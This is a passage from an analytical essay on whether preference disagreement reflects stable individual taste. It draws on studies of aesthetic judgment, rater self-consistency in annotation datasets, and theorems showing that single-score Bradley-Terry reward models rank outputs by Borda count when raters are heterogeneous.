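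All of this applies to pairs drawn at random. A shared score would predict preferences better for pairs that differ widely in general appeal, and worse for pairs that are nearly equal, where private taste almost entirely decides the choice. Hume made a similar point when he wrote that we sometimes accept that all tastes are equal when two works are close in merit, but find the idea absurd when comparing Milton with Ogilby.

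### Landscapes, buildings and voices

Low agreement may not be limited to abstract art, even though such art gives viewers little to agree about. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared faces and natural landscapes with architecture and works of art. In one task, people rated how pleasing the images were. In the other, they had to press keys rapidly to keep a favourite image on the screen (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018). In both tasks, people agreed most about faces, less about landscapes, and very little about architecture and art.

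Starr (2023), one of the team, later reported in *Aesthetic experience models human learning* that the shared part of the repeatable variation was 66% for faces and only 8% for artworks. The table applies the formula for a match to these figures and adds the Vienna results for comparison.

| Images | Study | Shared part of repeatable variation | Best possible match with one person's stable choice |
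|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Vessel and colleagues | 66% | 80% |
| Faces | Leder and colleagues | 64% | 79% |
| Natural landscapes | Vessel and colleagues | 29% | 68% |
| Abstract paintings | Leder and colleagues | 26% | 67% |
| Interiors of buildings | Vessel and colleagues | 12% | 61% |
| Exteriors of buildings | Vessel and colleagues | 11% | 61% |
| Artworks | Vessel and colleagues | 8% | 59% |

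Vessel and colleagues found that people repeated their own judgments about equally well for every kind of image, so carelessness doesn't explain why they agreed less about art. The institute's announcement overstates the disagreement when it says that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. With 8% shared taste, two people's preferences are close to unrelated, not opposed.

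The team tentatively suggests that people learn to value similar features in faces and landscapes because these matter more in daily decisions. That would fit the results, but the team proposed it after seeing them, and the two studies of pictures don't test it.

Similar results have come from other methods and senses. Chamberlain's review of research on visual preferences describes earlier work by Vessel and Nava Rubin in which people chose between pairs of images, as raters do for a reward model. Taste was again highly individual for abstract images, but not for pictures of the real world. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024) extended the approach to sound. In that study, 22 classically trained women sang the same melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and taste in voices also proved highly individual.

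These percentages depend partly on what people are asked to rate. Kramer and colleagues had students rate photographs of celebrities aged from about 20 to 70. For the unfamiliar celebrities, 59% of the repeatable variation in ratings of trustworthiness was shared. Albohn and colleagues had people rate 120 faces with neutral expressions, and shared impressions of trustworthiness explained less than 4% of the variation. The two teams measured the share in somewhat different ways, but the gap is far too wide for that alone to explain it. People have less to agree on when the faces in a set are much alike.

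### What private taste contains

Kramer and colleagues asked two questions that help show what the beholder index measures. Some students judged how old each person looked, and others judged how much each person looked like the student's own mother or father. For strangers' faces, 82% of the repeatable variation in judgments of age was shared, compared with only 18% for resemblance to a parent.

The question about parents fits the contextualist account of taste exactly, because each student is talking about her own mother. By this measure, liking for abstract art (26% shared in Vienna) is almost as personal. That doesn't prove the contextualists right about art, because a high index shows that people differ from one another and give the same answers when asked again, and a realist can say that some of them are wrong each time.

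The results for age illustrate the realist's point. About 18% of the repeatable variation was private, although judging how old a man looks leaves little room for taste. A student who always assumes that grey-haired men are very old will overestimate the ages of the same faces every time, and the calculation will count her habit as private taste.

Twin studies offer some evidence on where private taste comes from. Starr cites a study of identical twins which found that environment does more than genes to explain why people depart from the common view of which faces are attractive. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (2024) examined how closely each twin's taste followed the average. For abstract images, differences between people on this measure seemed to come entirely from environment, including the environment that twins in a family share.

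That last detail fits Bourdieu's view that upbringing shapes taste. But two twins could have equally unusual tastes and still like opposite things, so how typical a person's taste is doesn't tell us what the person likes. And a preference isn't a mistake just because it comes from upbringing, any more than a native language is a mistake because people learn it at home.

### Do experts agree more?

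Hume expected practice and comparison to bring critics closer together. *Warm, lively, rough?* (Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020) compared 50 students of art history with 50 psychology students, who knew and cared much less about art. Everyone rated three abstract works, by Wassily Kandinsky, Joan Miró and Fritz Winter, along with single lines and patches of colour taken from them. They used 14 scales, such as warm to cold and dislike to like, and repeated the ratings at least two days later.

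The art historians did not consistently agree with each other more than the psychology students did. For liking the whole pictures, their beholder index was 0.81, against 0.91 for the students. In the replication, a new group of 50 lay people had an index of 0.85. Since two groups of lay people differed by 0.06, the gap of 0.10 between experts and lay people is little evidence for Hume. Specker and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact value of an index. They could not calculate a margin of error for it, nor could one be calculated in the Vienna study of faces and paintings.

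This is a weak test of Hume in any case. Three pictures are very few for estimating shared taste, and the researchers chose fairly similar ones. All three are by established artists, so they may be close enough in merit that Hume would consider differences in preference between them blameless. Chakrabarty and colleagues found more agreement among trained readers about human and AI passages, but those passages may have differed more in quality.

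Viewers agreed more about some qualities of the pictures than about how much they liked them. For the whole pictures, the index was 0.34 for warm or cold, 0.41 for happy or sad, and 0.43 for heavy or light, compared with 0.86 for liking. More than half of the repeatable variation in the first three ratings was therefore shared. This partly supports Brogaard's idea that people have more common ground when a word describes a work as well as evaluating it, but viewers agreed much less about whether the pictures were lively or aggressive, and hardly at all about whether they were bodily or spiritual.

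### Looking longer at bad paintings

The mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, offers a rival to Hume's explanation of why some works last. If famous paintings are popular because museums and textbooks show them so often, the test of time measures how much exposure a work has had rather than how good it is.

Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, describe a 2003 experiment that seems to support the rival view, that exposure works on its own. The psychologist James Cutting briefly showed his students famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, and showed the lesser-known ones four times as often. Afterwards the students chose the lesser-known works more often than other students did. But all of these paintings were arguably good, and if exposure works on its own, it should help bad paintings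 too.

Meskin and colleagues tested repeated exposure with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose pictures of glowing cottages sold in enormous numbers and appalled critics, and with landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais for comparison. People who saw Kinkade's paintings more often liked them less. A University of Leeds statement, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, adds that people liked Millais's paintings more as they saw them more often. The paper's abstract, quoted by Improbable Research in *“Mere Exposure to Bad Art” and The Museum of Bad Art* (2013), reports only the drop for bad art, so that finding is safer to rely on.

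The drop is a problem for the view that familiarity explains everything, and Hume would predict it if the extra looks revealed faults. But the experiment had only one supposedly bad painter, whom the researchers chose because critics despise him. His pictures may be so sentimental that people tire of them quickly, which isn't obviously the same as being bad. Bourdieu would add that university students have probably picked up the idea that paintings of cottages at sunset are vulgar.

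More basically, the experiment measured average liking, whereas Hume claimed that verdicts converge. An average can fall because everyone likes the pictures a little less or because a few people come to hate them while the rest don't change. To test Hume's claim, researchers could have people rate a varied set of paintings twice, spend months looking carefully, and then rate each painting twice more. If Hume is right, private taste should shrink relative to shared taste.

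## Annotator studies: is disagreement in preference data stable?

Unlike psychologists who study taste, developers who collect preference labels rarely ask anyone the same question twice. They do measure how often raters agree with one another, and some researchers have tried to infer why raters disagree from just one answer per rater to each question.

### How often raters agree

For *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three experts compared stories by a newly trained language model with stories by a baseline model. Any two of them agreed on the better story between 77% and 85% of the time, a little higher than the 73% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors in 2022. Raters agree more easily when one output is clearly better, so the higher figures don't mean that raters agree more than they used to.

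Agreement looks much weaker after a correction for chance. Two public datasets of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, have weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39, where the weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Pooling the raters hides this disagreement because, as with the abstract paintings in Vienna, the average can be steady while individuals differ a great deal. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), raters chose between chatbot answers that contained advertisements. When the researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves, the preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97.

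Some agreement may also be insincere. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers who put the client's wishes ahead of their own views because dissent could cost them money.

### What raters split over

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters judged each pair and said whether their favourite was significantly or slightly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang's team treated the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. Earlier releases of both datasets gave only the combined labels, and the earlier HelpSteer2 release also left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

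The team counted a pair as split if raters preferred different answers, unless all of their preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. The team read 100 split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
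|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
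| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims or broken output | 14% | 24% |

These causes call for different remedies. One prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described such a server, and the other behaved like one. Raters who disagreed may have understood the request differently, and a clearer prompt could have resolved the disagreement. Whether a chatbot should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government is a policy question, which suits Coyne's idea of a representative vote. The aesthetic taste cases, such as two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", are closest to the autumn poems.

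Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual leanings rather than mistakes, but their evidence is too weak to establish this. They inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking raters for their reasons or testing whether they would choose the same way again. If one answer has 356 words and the other 53, raters could plausibly disagree about length. But a rater who chose the long answer one day might choose the short one the next, in which case her label would be very little evidence of her taste.

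### Confident scores for split votes

The same team tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among raters. They trained several models on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model and evaluated them on 500 new pairs of answers from each dataset. Ideally, a model would give the two answers in a pair very different scores when raters agree and similar scores when they don't.

To check this, the researchers used the gap between the two responses' scores to guess which pairs had strongly divided the raters. They measured success by the chance that a divided pair has a smaller gap than an agreed one, which would be 50% if the gap were unrelated to disagreement. The single-score models scored between 40% and 49%, including two large ones built by other teams. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't help. For MultiPref, it lowered the probability that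 the Bradley-Terry model gave to the response it ranked higher from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where raters agreed, so the model became less confident but no better at identifying divided pairs. Models that predict a spread of scores did better, reaching 65% at best.

The Bradley-Terry formula can represent an even split by giving both answers the same score. But a reward model mostly scores new prompts, so it has to learn from other examples which kinds of answer pairs divide people, and these models did not learn this. A language model trained on their scores is therefore pushed about as hard towards one side of a divided vote as towards a unanimous favourite.

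Many developers now use language models as judges, and these judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. The team also examined the 50 prompts that its own model rated most divisive in a benchmark called WildBench. For 21 of them, some answers complied with the request and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred the ones that complied.

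Whether such confidence is a fault depends on why the raters split. A large reward gap is correct if three raters chose the better answer and the fourth misread it, but it doesn't reflect the fourth rater's taste if she has a lasting preference for short answers.

### Comparing raters with themselves

Repeated answers make it possible to tell these cases apart. Suppose rater i picks output A with probability p_i each time she sees a certain pair, and p̄ is the average of p_i over all raters. Then

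agreement with oneself = average of [p_i² + (1 − p_i)²]

agreement with someone else = p̄² + (1 − p̄)²

The first exceeds the second by exactly twice the variance of p_i. If everyone leans the same way to the same degree, the variance is zero, and people disagree with others only as often as they disagree with themselves. If the hundred readers of the autumn poems have firm tastes, each agrees with herself every time but with another reader only 52% of the time. The stable share of disagreement is therefore

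stable share = (agreement with oneself − agreement with others) / (1 − agreement with others)

This assumes that raters neither remember their first answers nor really change their minds in between.

Very few researchers collect the data this requires. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves, over half of them about machine translation. For their own test, they chose items that earlier raters had disagreed about. Sixteen people labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then relabelled them two weeks later. The last column applies the formula to their results.

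| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself | Stable share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this post offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Does this expression refer to anything? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

The raters' inconsistency with themselves could thus account for more than three-quarters of their disagreement with each other. By comparison, if the Vienna ratings of abstract paintings were turned into choices between random pairs, people would agree with others 56% of the time and with themselves 76% of the time, so a little under half of their disagreement with others would be stable.

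The stable share was highest for the question about logic. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected offence and sentiment to be the more subjective tasks, but their results didn't support this. The percentages are rough because the study used only 16 raters and only difficult items. Still, they show why stable disagreement isn't always a difference of taste, since a person can misunderstand "follows from" in the same way every time.

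Two researchers read the items and tried to sort them into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. They agreed little on most of the tasks, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, and their final labels didn't explain how consistently raters had answered when items were repeated. Zhang and colleagues agreed better on the causes of disagreement (kappas just under 0.6), but they had no repeated answers to check those causes against.

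Raters did not state a preference in any of those four tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters gave stable answers when they saw pairs of chatbot responses again in reverse order, but they were judging how similar the responses were. The ten people who repeated preference comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same response 68% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their first preference had been strong. In some of the other comparisons, they may have decided the second time that the two responses were about equal.

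Even this study can't be used to calculate how much disagreement is stable, because each participant compared answers to their own past questions, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The 73% agreement between raters from InstructGPT can't be used instead, because it is higher than the 68% agreement of raters with themselves, which shouldn't happen if the people and the pairs are the same. Repeat labels for preference comparisons are rare, and without them nobody can measure how much of the disagreement in a preference dataset is stable.

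Because of this inconsistency, the team kept only the strong preferences, 291 of 821 judgments. Their reward model predicted 72.8% of these for people it had not seen in training, nearly the rate at which the ten participants repeated their own strong preferences. A model could still do much better. A rater who picks her real favourite 85% of the time will repeat herself only about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), but a model that knew her favourite would predict her choice correctly 85% of the time.

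### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers should ask whether labels express preferences at all before arguing about how to combine them. They rank their four kinds of response by how much each reveals about what a person values. Genuine preferences reveal the most, constructed preferences reveal less, and non-attitudes and measurement artifacts reveal nothing.

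Researchers have proposed four tests of whether a rater's preferences are stable. If her answer changes when she sees the same item at another time, that suggests a non-attitude. If it changes when the same request is worded differently, that suggests a constructed preference. If it changes when the same two outputs appear in the opposite order, that suggests carelessness. The fourth test checks whether her answers to different questions about one value fit together. If they don't, it could mean either that she has no view or that she hasn't settled on one.

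The team applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%). In an appendix that uses a far larger pool of pairs, the rate is 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs count as alike.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were identical. One person scored a correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache at 89 points on one occasion and 15 on another. Another person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

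These are real repeats, but the team selected them because the scores differed, so they show that some people score the same thing very differently, but not how often. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any reason to have a preference about the exchange, so it isn't surprising that all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified that way.

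In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared each rater's scores on three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request about overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. But raters scored the first request 15 points higher on average, so they may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

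The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The team sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of her scores within a theme by the variance of equally many of her scores picked at random. They called raters with a high ratio inconsistent, then repeatedly drew panels of five and compared the verdicts. (The appendix gives only counts: 17 prompts changed sides when the panels came from the steadier half of the raters, and 11 when they came from the other half.)

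This ratio doesn't measure whether raters would give the same scores again. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from a worried parent's question to a demand for instructions. One rater scores them all above 90, while another gives them 10, 30, 60, 80 and 95 and would give the same scores next week. If both raters' scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second rater counts as less consistent, though she may just be drawing finer distinctions.

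The raters that the method classifies as consistent also scored requests 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases verdicts towards leniency. But the filter could equally be removing lenient people, which would flip some verdicts even if every rater repeated every score exactly. The 18.6% therefore shows that verdicts depend on who votes, but it doesn't show that the excluded votes were noise.

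### One truth, or one for each rater

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) offer a way to decide whether raters are aiming at the same answer. In their first model, each item has one true label, and raters miss it because the item is hard, because they have a lasting tendency to err, or because they are tired or distracted that day. The second model adds a term for each pair of rater and item, representing how that rater sincerely and consistently reads that item. This term corresponds to private taste in the beholder index.

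Their diagnostic has raters check one another's labels. It estimates how much the chance of approval depends on the item, the labeler, the checker, and the pairing of the two people. If nearly all the variation comes from items, some items are hard for everyone and a single truth is a reasonable assumption. Large differences between people, or pairs who regularly accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's, suggest several truths.

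They tried this on VariErr NLI, a dataset of 500 items about whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "the bird can talk" follows from "there is a bird in a cage that can talk". Four raters chose labels and wrote their reasons. Two months later they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without being told whose they were. The estimated variance was 1.16 for the rater who judged the label, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the pairing and 0.02 for the rater who gave the label.

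Chew and colleagues conclude that a separate truth for each rater describes the task better, but their numbers only partly support this. The largest component reflects how strict people are when they check labels, much like a generous rater giving every painting an extra half point. The pairing, which comes closest to a difference in how people read the sentences, accounts for only about a tenth of the total, and items account for four times as much. With only four raters, one unusually strict person could change these proportions.

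Another of their results is better evidence for lasting differences. When an item was ambiguous, raters were much more likely to disagree with the consensus but less likely to reject their own label two months later. Their readings apparently still made sense to them. But accepting a reason you once wrote is easier than reaching the same answer again from scratch, and the team warns that two raters may agree because they share a bad shortcut.

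Raters in this study judged what follows from a sentence, not what they liked. The study shows that a method for detecting individual standards can be applied to labels, but it doesn't measure how much of the disagreement over poems or chatbot answers comes from taste.

### Experts and other readers on stories

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied creative writing, which is closer to the question. Trained readers agreed with each other more than other readers did, and the gap widened when the AI became a better writer. After the team trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, kappa for writing quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 among trained readers, but only from 0.08 to 0.12 among the others. The trained readers had rejected the AI's passages when it was only prompted, but now chose them about 58% of the time. The other readers chose them about 70% of the time.

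At those rates, a kappa of 0.67 means two trained readers picked the same passage roughly 84% of the time. They mostly agreed on which pairs the human had won, so they weren't simply choosing for or against AI. Two of the other readers would have picked the same passage about 63% of the time, barely more than the 58% expected by chance given their shared leaning towards the AI. Their tastes may be highly individual, or they may have been close to guessing.

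Other studies also found high agreement among trained raters. In *RAVEL* (2026), 36 university graduates, most with degrees in subjects such as literature and journalism, scored AI-written texts. Each text received two scores, and the kappa was 0.71. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience scored 431 stories, and their reliability ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the quality scored and the measure used. These figures are far higher than those mentioned earlier for expert agreement on arguments and manuscripts. Experts may find it easier to agree about texts that differ widely in competence, as people do about faces that differ widely in attractiveness.

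Agreement also depends on which quality raters are judging. The crowdworkers in *The Next Chapter* (2023) agreed more about whether a story was coherent and logical than about whether it was interesting. They also agreed less about fluency, apparently because some of them were much stricter about grammar. Clearer instructions could reduce that kind of disagreement without changing anyone's taste.

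Repeating a few comparisons would help separate taste from guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5–8% of their items again, ideally in a later session. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to estimate consistency across a large group but not to judge one person. A rater who gives the same answer 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 items. Several raters would also have to judge each repeated pair, because the stable share of disagreement depends on how often raters agree with each other as well as with themselves.

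## Theorems on fitting: what one score learns from mixed raters

Even if most of the disagreement in a dataset were stable, developers could still fit one score to everybody's labels, and training would run as usual. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex, meaning it is bowl-shaped when plotted against the scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with a small penalty on large scores the bowl has exactly one lowest point, however much the raters disagree. So a best-fitting score always exists, but it is less obvious what that score measures when the raters have different tastes.

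### From many curves to one number

Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but with her own utilities, meaning the values she personally gives to the outputs. Write d_i for rater i's utility for A minus her utility for B. She chooses A with probability σ(d_i), where σ is the logistic curve in that formula. If the labels don't record who gave them, the reward model learns only from the pooled share of choices for A, which is an average of these curves:

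P = average of σ(d_i)

fitted score difference = log(P / (1 − P))

Now suppose A is better by 2 units for 60% of raters and worse by 4 units for the other 40%. Then

P = 0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

and the fitted difference is log(0.536/0.464), or about +0.14, so A gets the higher score. But the average difference in utility is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B.

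The two disagree because the logistic curve flattens out for strong preferences. A rater who prefers B by 2 units chooses it 88% of the time. At 4 units she chooses it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference can hardly change her choices. If the minority disliked A by 40 units instead of 4, the pooled share would fall only from 0.536 to 0.528, and A would still win. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same fault in general terms, saying that weak preferences get too much influence and strong ones too little.

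Training can amplify this small lead. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a language model that started equally likely to write either output would end up writing A about four times as often as B. If the score difference were instead the average utility difference, the model would write B about 55 times as often as A.

The average makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same thing for every rater, and that assumption is disputed. So the fitted score isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the average. In this model, a difference of 4 means only that a rater would choose B 98 times in 100. She might hate A, or she might mildly but very reliably prefer B.

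With only two outputs, the fitted difference reproduces the pooled share exactly. With three, the fitted differences usually can't reproduce every pooled share, because Bradley-Terry differences have to add up. Suppose the majority prefer A to B by 2 units and B to a third output, C, by another 2, while the minority rank them in the opposite order with gaps of 4. The pooled choices imply a difference of 0.14 between A and B and between B and C, so A should lead C by 0.29. The actual share choosing A over C is 58.9%, which implies a lead of 0.36. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of several.

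The misfit can be tiny, though. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best single set of scores predicts that 54.2% will choose A over B and 58.3% will choose A over C. Both predictions are within a percentage point of the true share, so the fit would give a developer no reason to suspect two opposed camps.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how such compromise scores rank the outputs. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the rater is, or whether the instructions asked for helpful answers or harmless ones. They prove that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks outputs by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An output's Borda count is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random output from the set:

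Borda count of A = average of P(A over X) across all outputs X

Here A counts as beating itself half the time. The proof takes three steps.

1. At the lowest point of the loss, raising or lowering A's score slightly makes no difference. This happens only when A's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins.
2. If A has a higher score than B, the formula gives A a better chance than B against every opponent. A's predicted total is therefore higher.
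3. Since the predicted totals equal the actual ones, A also has more actual wins, and so a higher Borda count.

The penalty on large scores adds a term in the first step but doesn't change the order. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and scores can take any value. A real reward model is a neural network trained on a limited sample, so it will only approximate this ranking.

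Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case where Borda count and average utility differ even though the majority prefers the output with higher average utility in every pair. This case is unlike the 60/40 example, where the majority prefers the output with lower average utility. Raters here always choose the output they value more.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
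| Utility for 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B gets the highest score, because it beats C 90% of the time, while A beats C only 60%.

The ranking of A and B therefore depends on how often C appears in the comparisons. B ranks first if C makes up more than a quarter of the opponents, and A ranks first if C makes up less. A developer could reverse the ranking by collecting more comparisons with C, even if no rater changed their mind. Shirali and colleagues stress that unlimited data doesn't remove this problem. They also show that direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, has the same problem.

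To see how often this might matter, they estimated the utilities of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, then calculated Borda counts for the possible answers. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. The calculations used estimated utilities, not real pairwise votes, but they suggest that the effect isn't confined to invented examples.

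Borda count can also favour an output that few people like much. In another of their examples, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility. But medium summaries get the highest score, because they win 50.3% of comparisons against long ones and 50.3% against short ones.

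### When the score matches the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the two rankings agree under a condition on how each rater's utility for an output differs from the average utility for that output. These differences must be independent from one output to the next and have the same distribution for every output, which roughly means that no output divides raters more than another. The distribution must also satisfy a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions meet.

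The model of taste used earlier for the Vienna paintings meets this condition if private taste is normally distributed and varies equally for every painting. A single score would then rank the paintings by average liking. The 60/40 example fails the condition because the raters' departures from the average are lopsided. The difference between A and B is 2.4 above average for 60% of raters and 3.6 below average for the others.

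The condition looks least plausible for outputs that are very important to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need it, so mentioning the grants has a higher average utility than omitting them, but a lower Borda count.

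They explain the difference by showing that an output's Borda count is the average, across raters, of its percentile in each rater's own ranking. A student who urgently needs the grant can rank that answer first, but she can't show how strongly she prefers it to the next one.

Their simulation shows how this affects divisive outputs. They numbered the outputs from 0 to 1 and set each output's average utility equal to its number. All raters agreed about outputs below 0.8. Above 0.8, half of the raters had double the average utility and half had none. The learned scores closely followed Borda count, which drops from about 0.89 just below 0.8 to about 0.45 just above it, even though average utility keeps rising.

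Whether this flattening is a defect depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and flattening gives some protection against that. But the protection is accidental, because the developer never decided how much a strong preference should count.

### What an even split can hide

A 50/50 split between two outputs could mean that every rater is torn, that half the raters firmly prefer each output, or that nobody has a preference and the form made them choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much the labels leave open. They describe the raters' answers to a question with three quantities:

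- μ is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B.
- τ is the persistent disagreement. If choosing A counts as +1 and B as −1, it is the variance between raters' own long-run average answers.
- α is the chance that a rater would decline to choose if the form allowed it.

If each rater answers once and anonymously, the labels determine μ but not α or τ, even with unlimited raters. Any values of α and τ produce the same labels as long as α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ².

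For the 60/40 vote on the autumn poems, μ is 0.2. Persistent disagreement could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.96, and as many as 80% of the raters could have no preference. If 20% preferred the rhyming poem and the other 80% chose at random, the rhyming poem would get 60% of the votes.

As before, asking the same raters again identifies the persistent part, τ, which equals the covariance between a rater's first and second answers. When answers split evenly, τ is 0 if every rater is equally likely to give either answer, and 1 if half the raters always give one answer and the rest always give the other.

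Asking raters the same question again can't distinguish a torn rater from one with no preference, because both give unpredictable answers. A "no preference" button can separate the two, but it doesn't show whether the remaining raters have firm tastes. A developer needs both repeated questions and the button to decide whether to average out the noise, personalise the system or ask people for more information.

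In the team's simulations, only combining both kinds of data reliably led to the right decision. Each simulated question had 512 ordinary labels, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with the option to abstain. Developers can't estimate these quantities for individual questions from datasets like Arena's, where nearly every comparison has a single vote.

### Identifying the camps

Knowing that there are two camps doesn't tell a developer what each one likes. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether the choices of an unlimited number of raters could reveal this if each rater answers only once. They assume that each rater gives a weight to every feature of an output, such as rhyme or length, and that the rater's utility for the output is the weighted sum of its features. They want to recover the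 distribution of weights across the population.

Choices between two outputs aren't enough. Suppose half the raters have a certain set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If the first group prefers A by d, the second prefers B by d, and the pooled share is

0.5 × σ(d) + 0.5 × σ(−d) = 0.5

This holds for every pair and every value of d. Two camps who feel strongly about rhyme produce the same labels as two camps who barely care, or as a population indifferent to everything.

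Adding a third output can help distinguish raters who disagree from raters who are indifferent. Suppose poem A rhymes throughout, B rhymes in half its lines and C doesn't rhyme at all. Half the raters have utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for the three poems, and the other half have the reverse. Every pair splits 50/50. But if raters pick a favourite from all three, with chances proportional to the exponentials of their utilities, about 44% choose A, 44% choose C and only 12% choose B. Indifferent raters would choose each poem a third of the time. B's low share can't be explained by B being a bad poem, because B would then also lose when paired with A or C.

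The economist Jeremy Fox and three co-authors published the general theorem in 2012. It shows that, under several conditions, the whole distribution of weights can be recovered when each rater picks one favourite from a set of at least three outputs. Very extreme weights must be rare enough for the distribution's averages to determine it, as they do for a normal distribution. The outputs must vary freely in all their features, so that developers can tell a taste for rhyme from a taste for brevity. The outputs a rater sees must also not depend on her taste.

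A developer can easily meet that last condition by assigning prompts at random. It is harder to meet on a website where people write their own prompts, since someone who loves rhyme may ask for more poems. The theorem also assumes that the features are known and that utility is a weighted sum of them. Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward models as an open question.

Companies that collect rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, already have richer data than pairwise comparisons, but the standard loss does not use the extra information.

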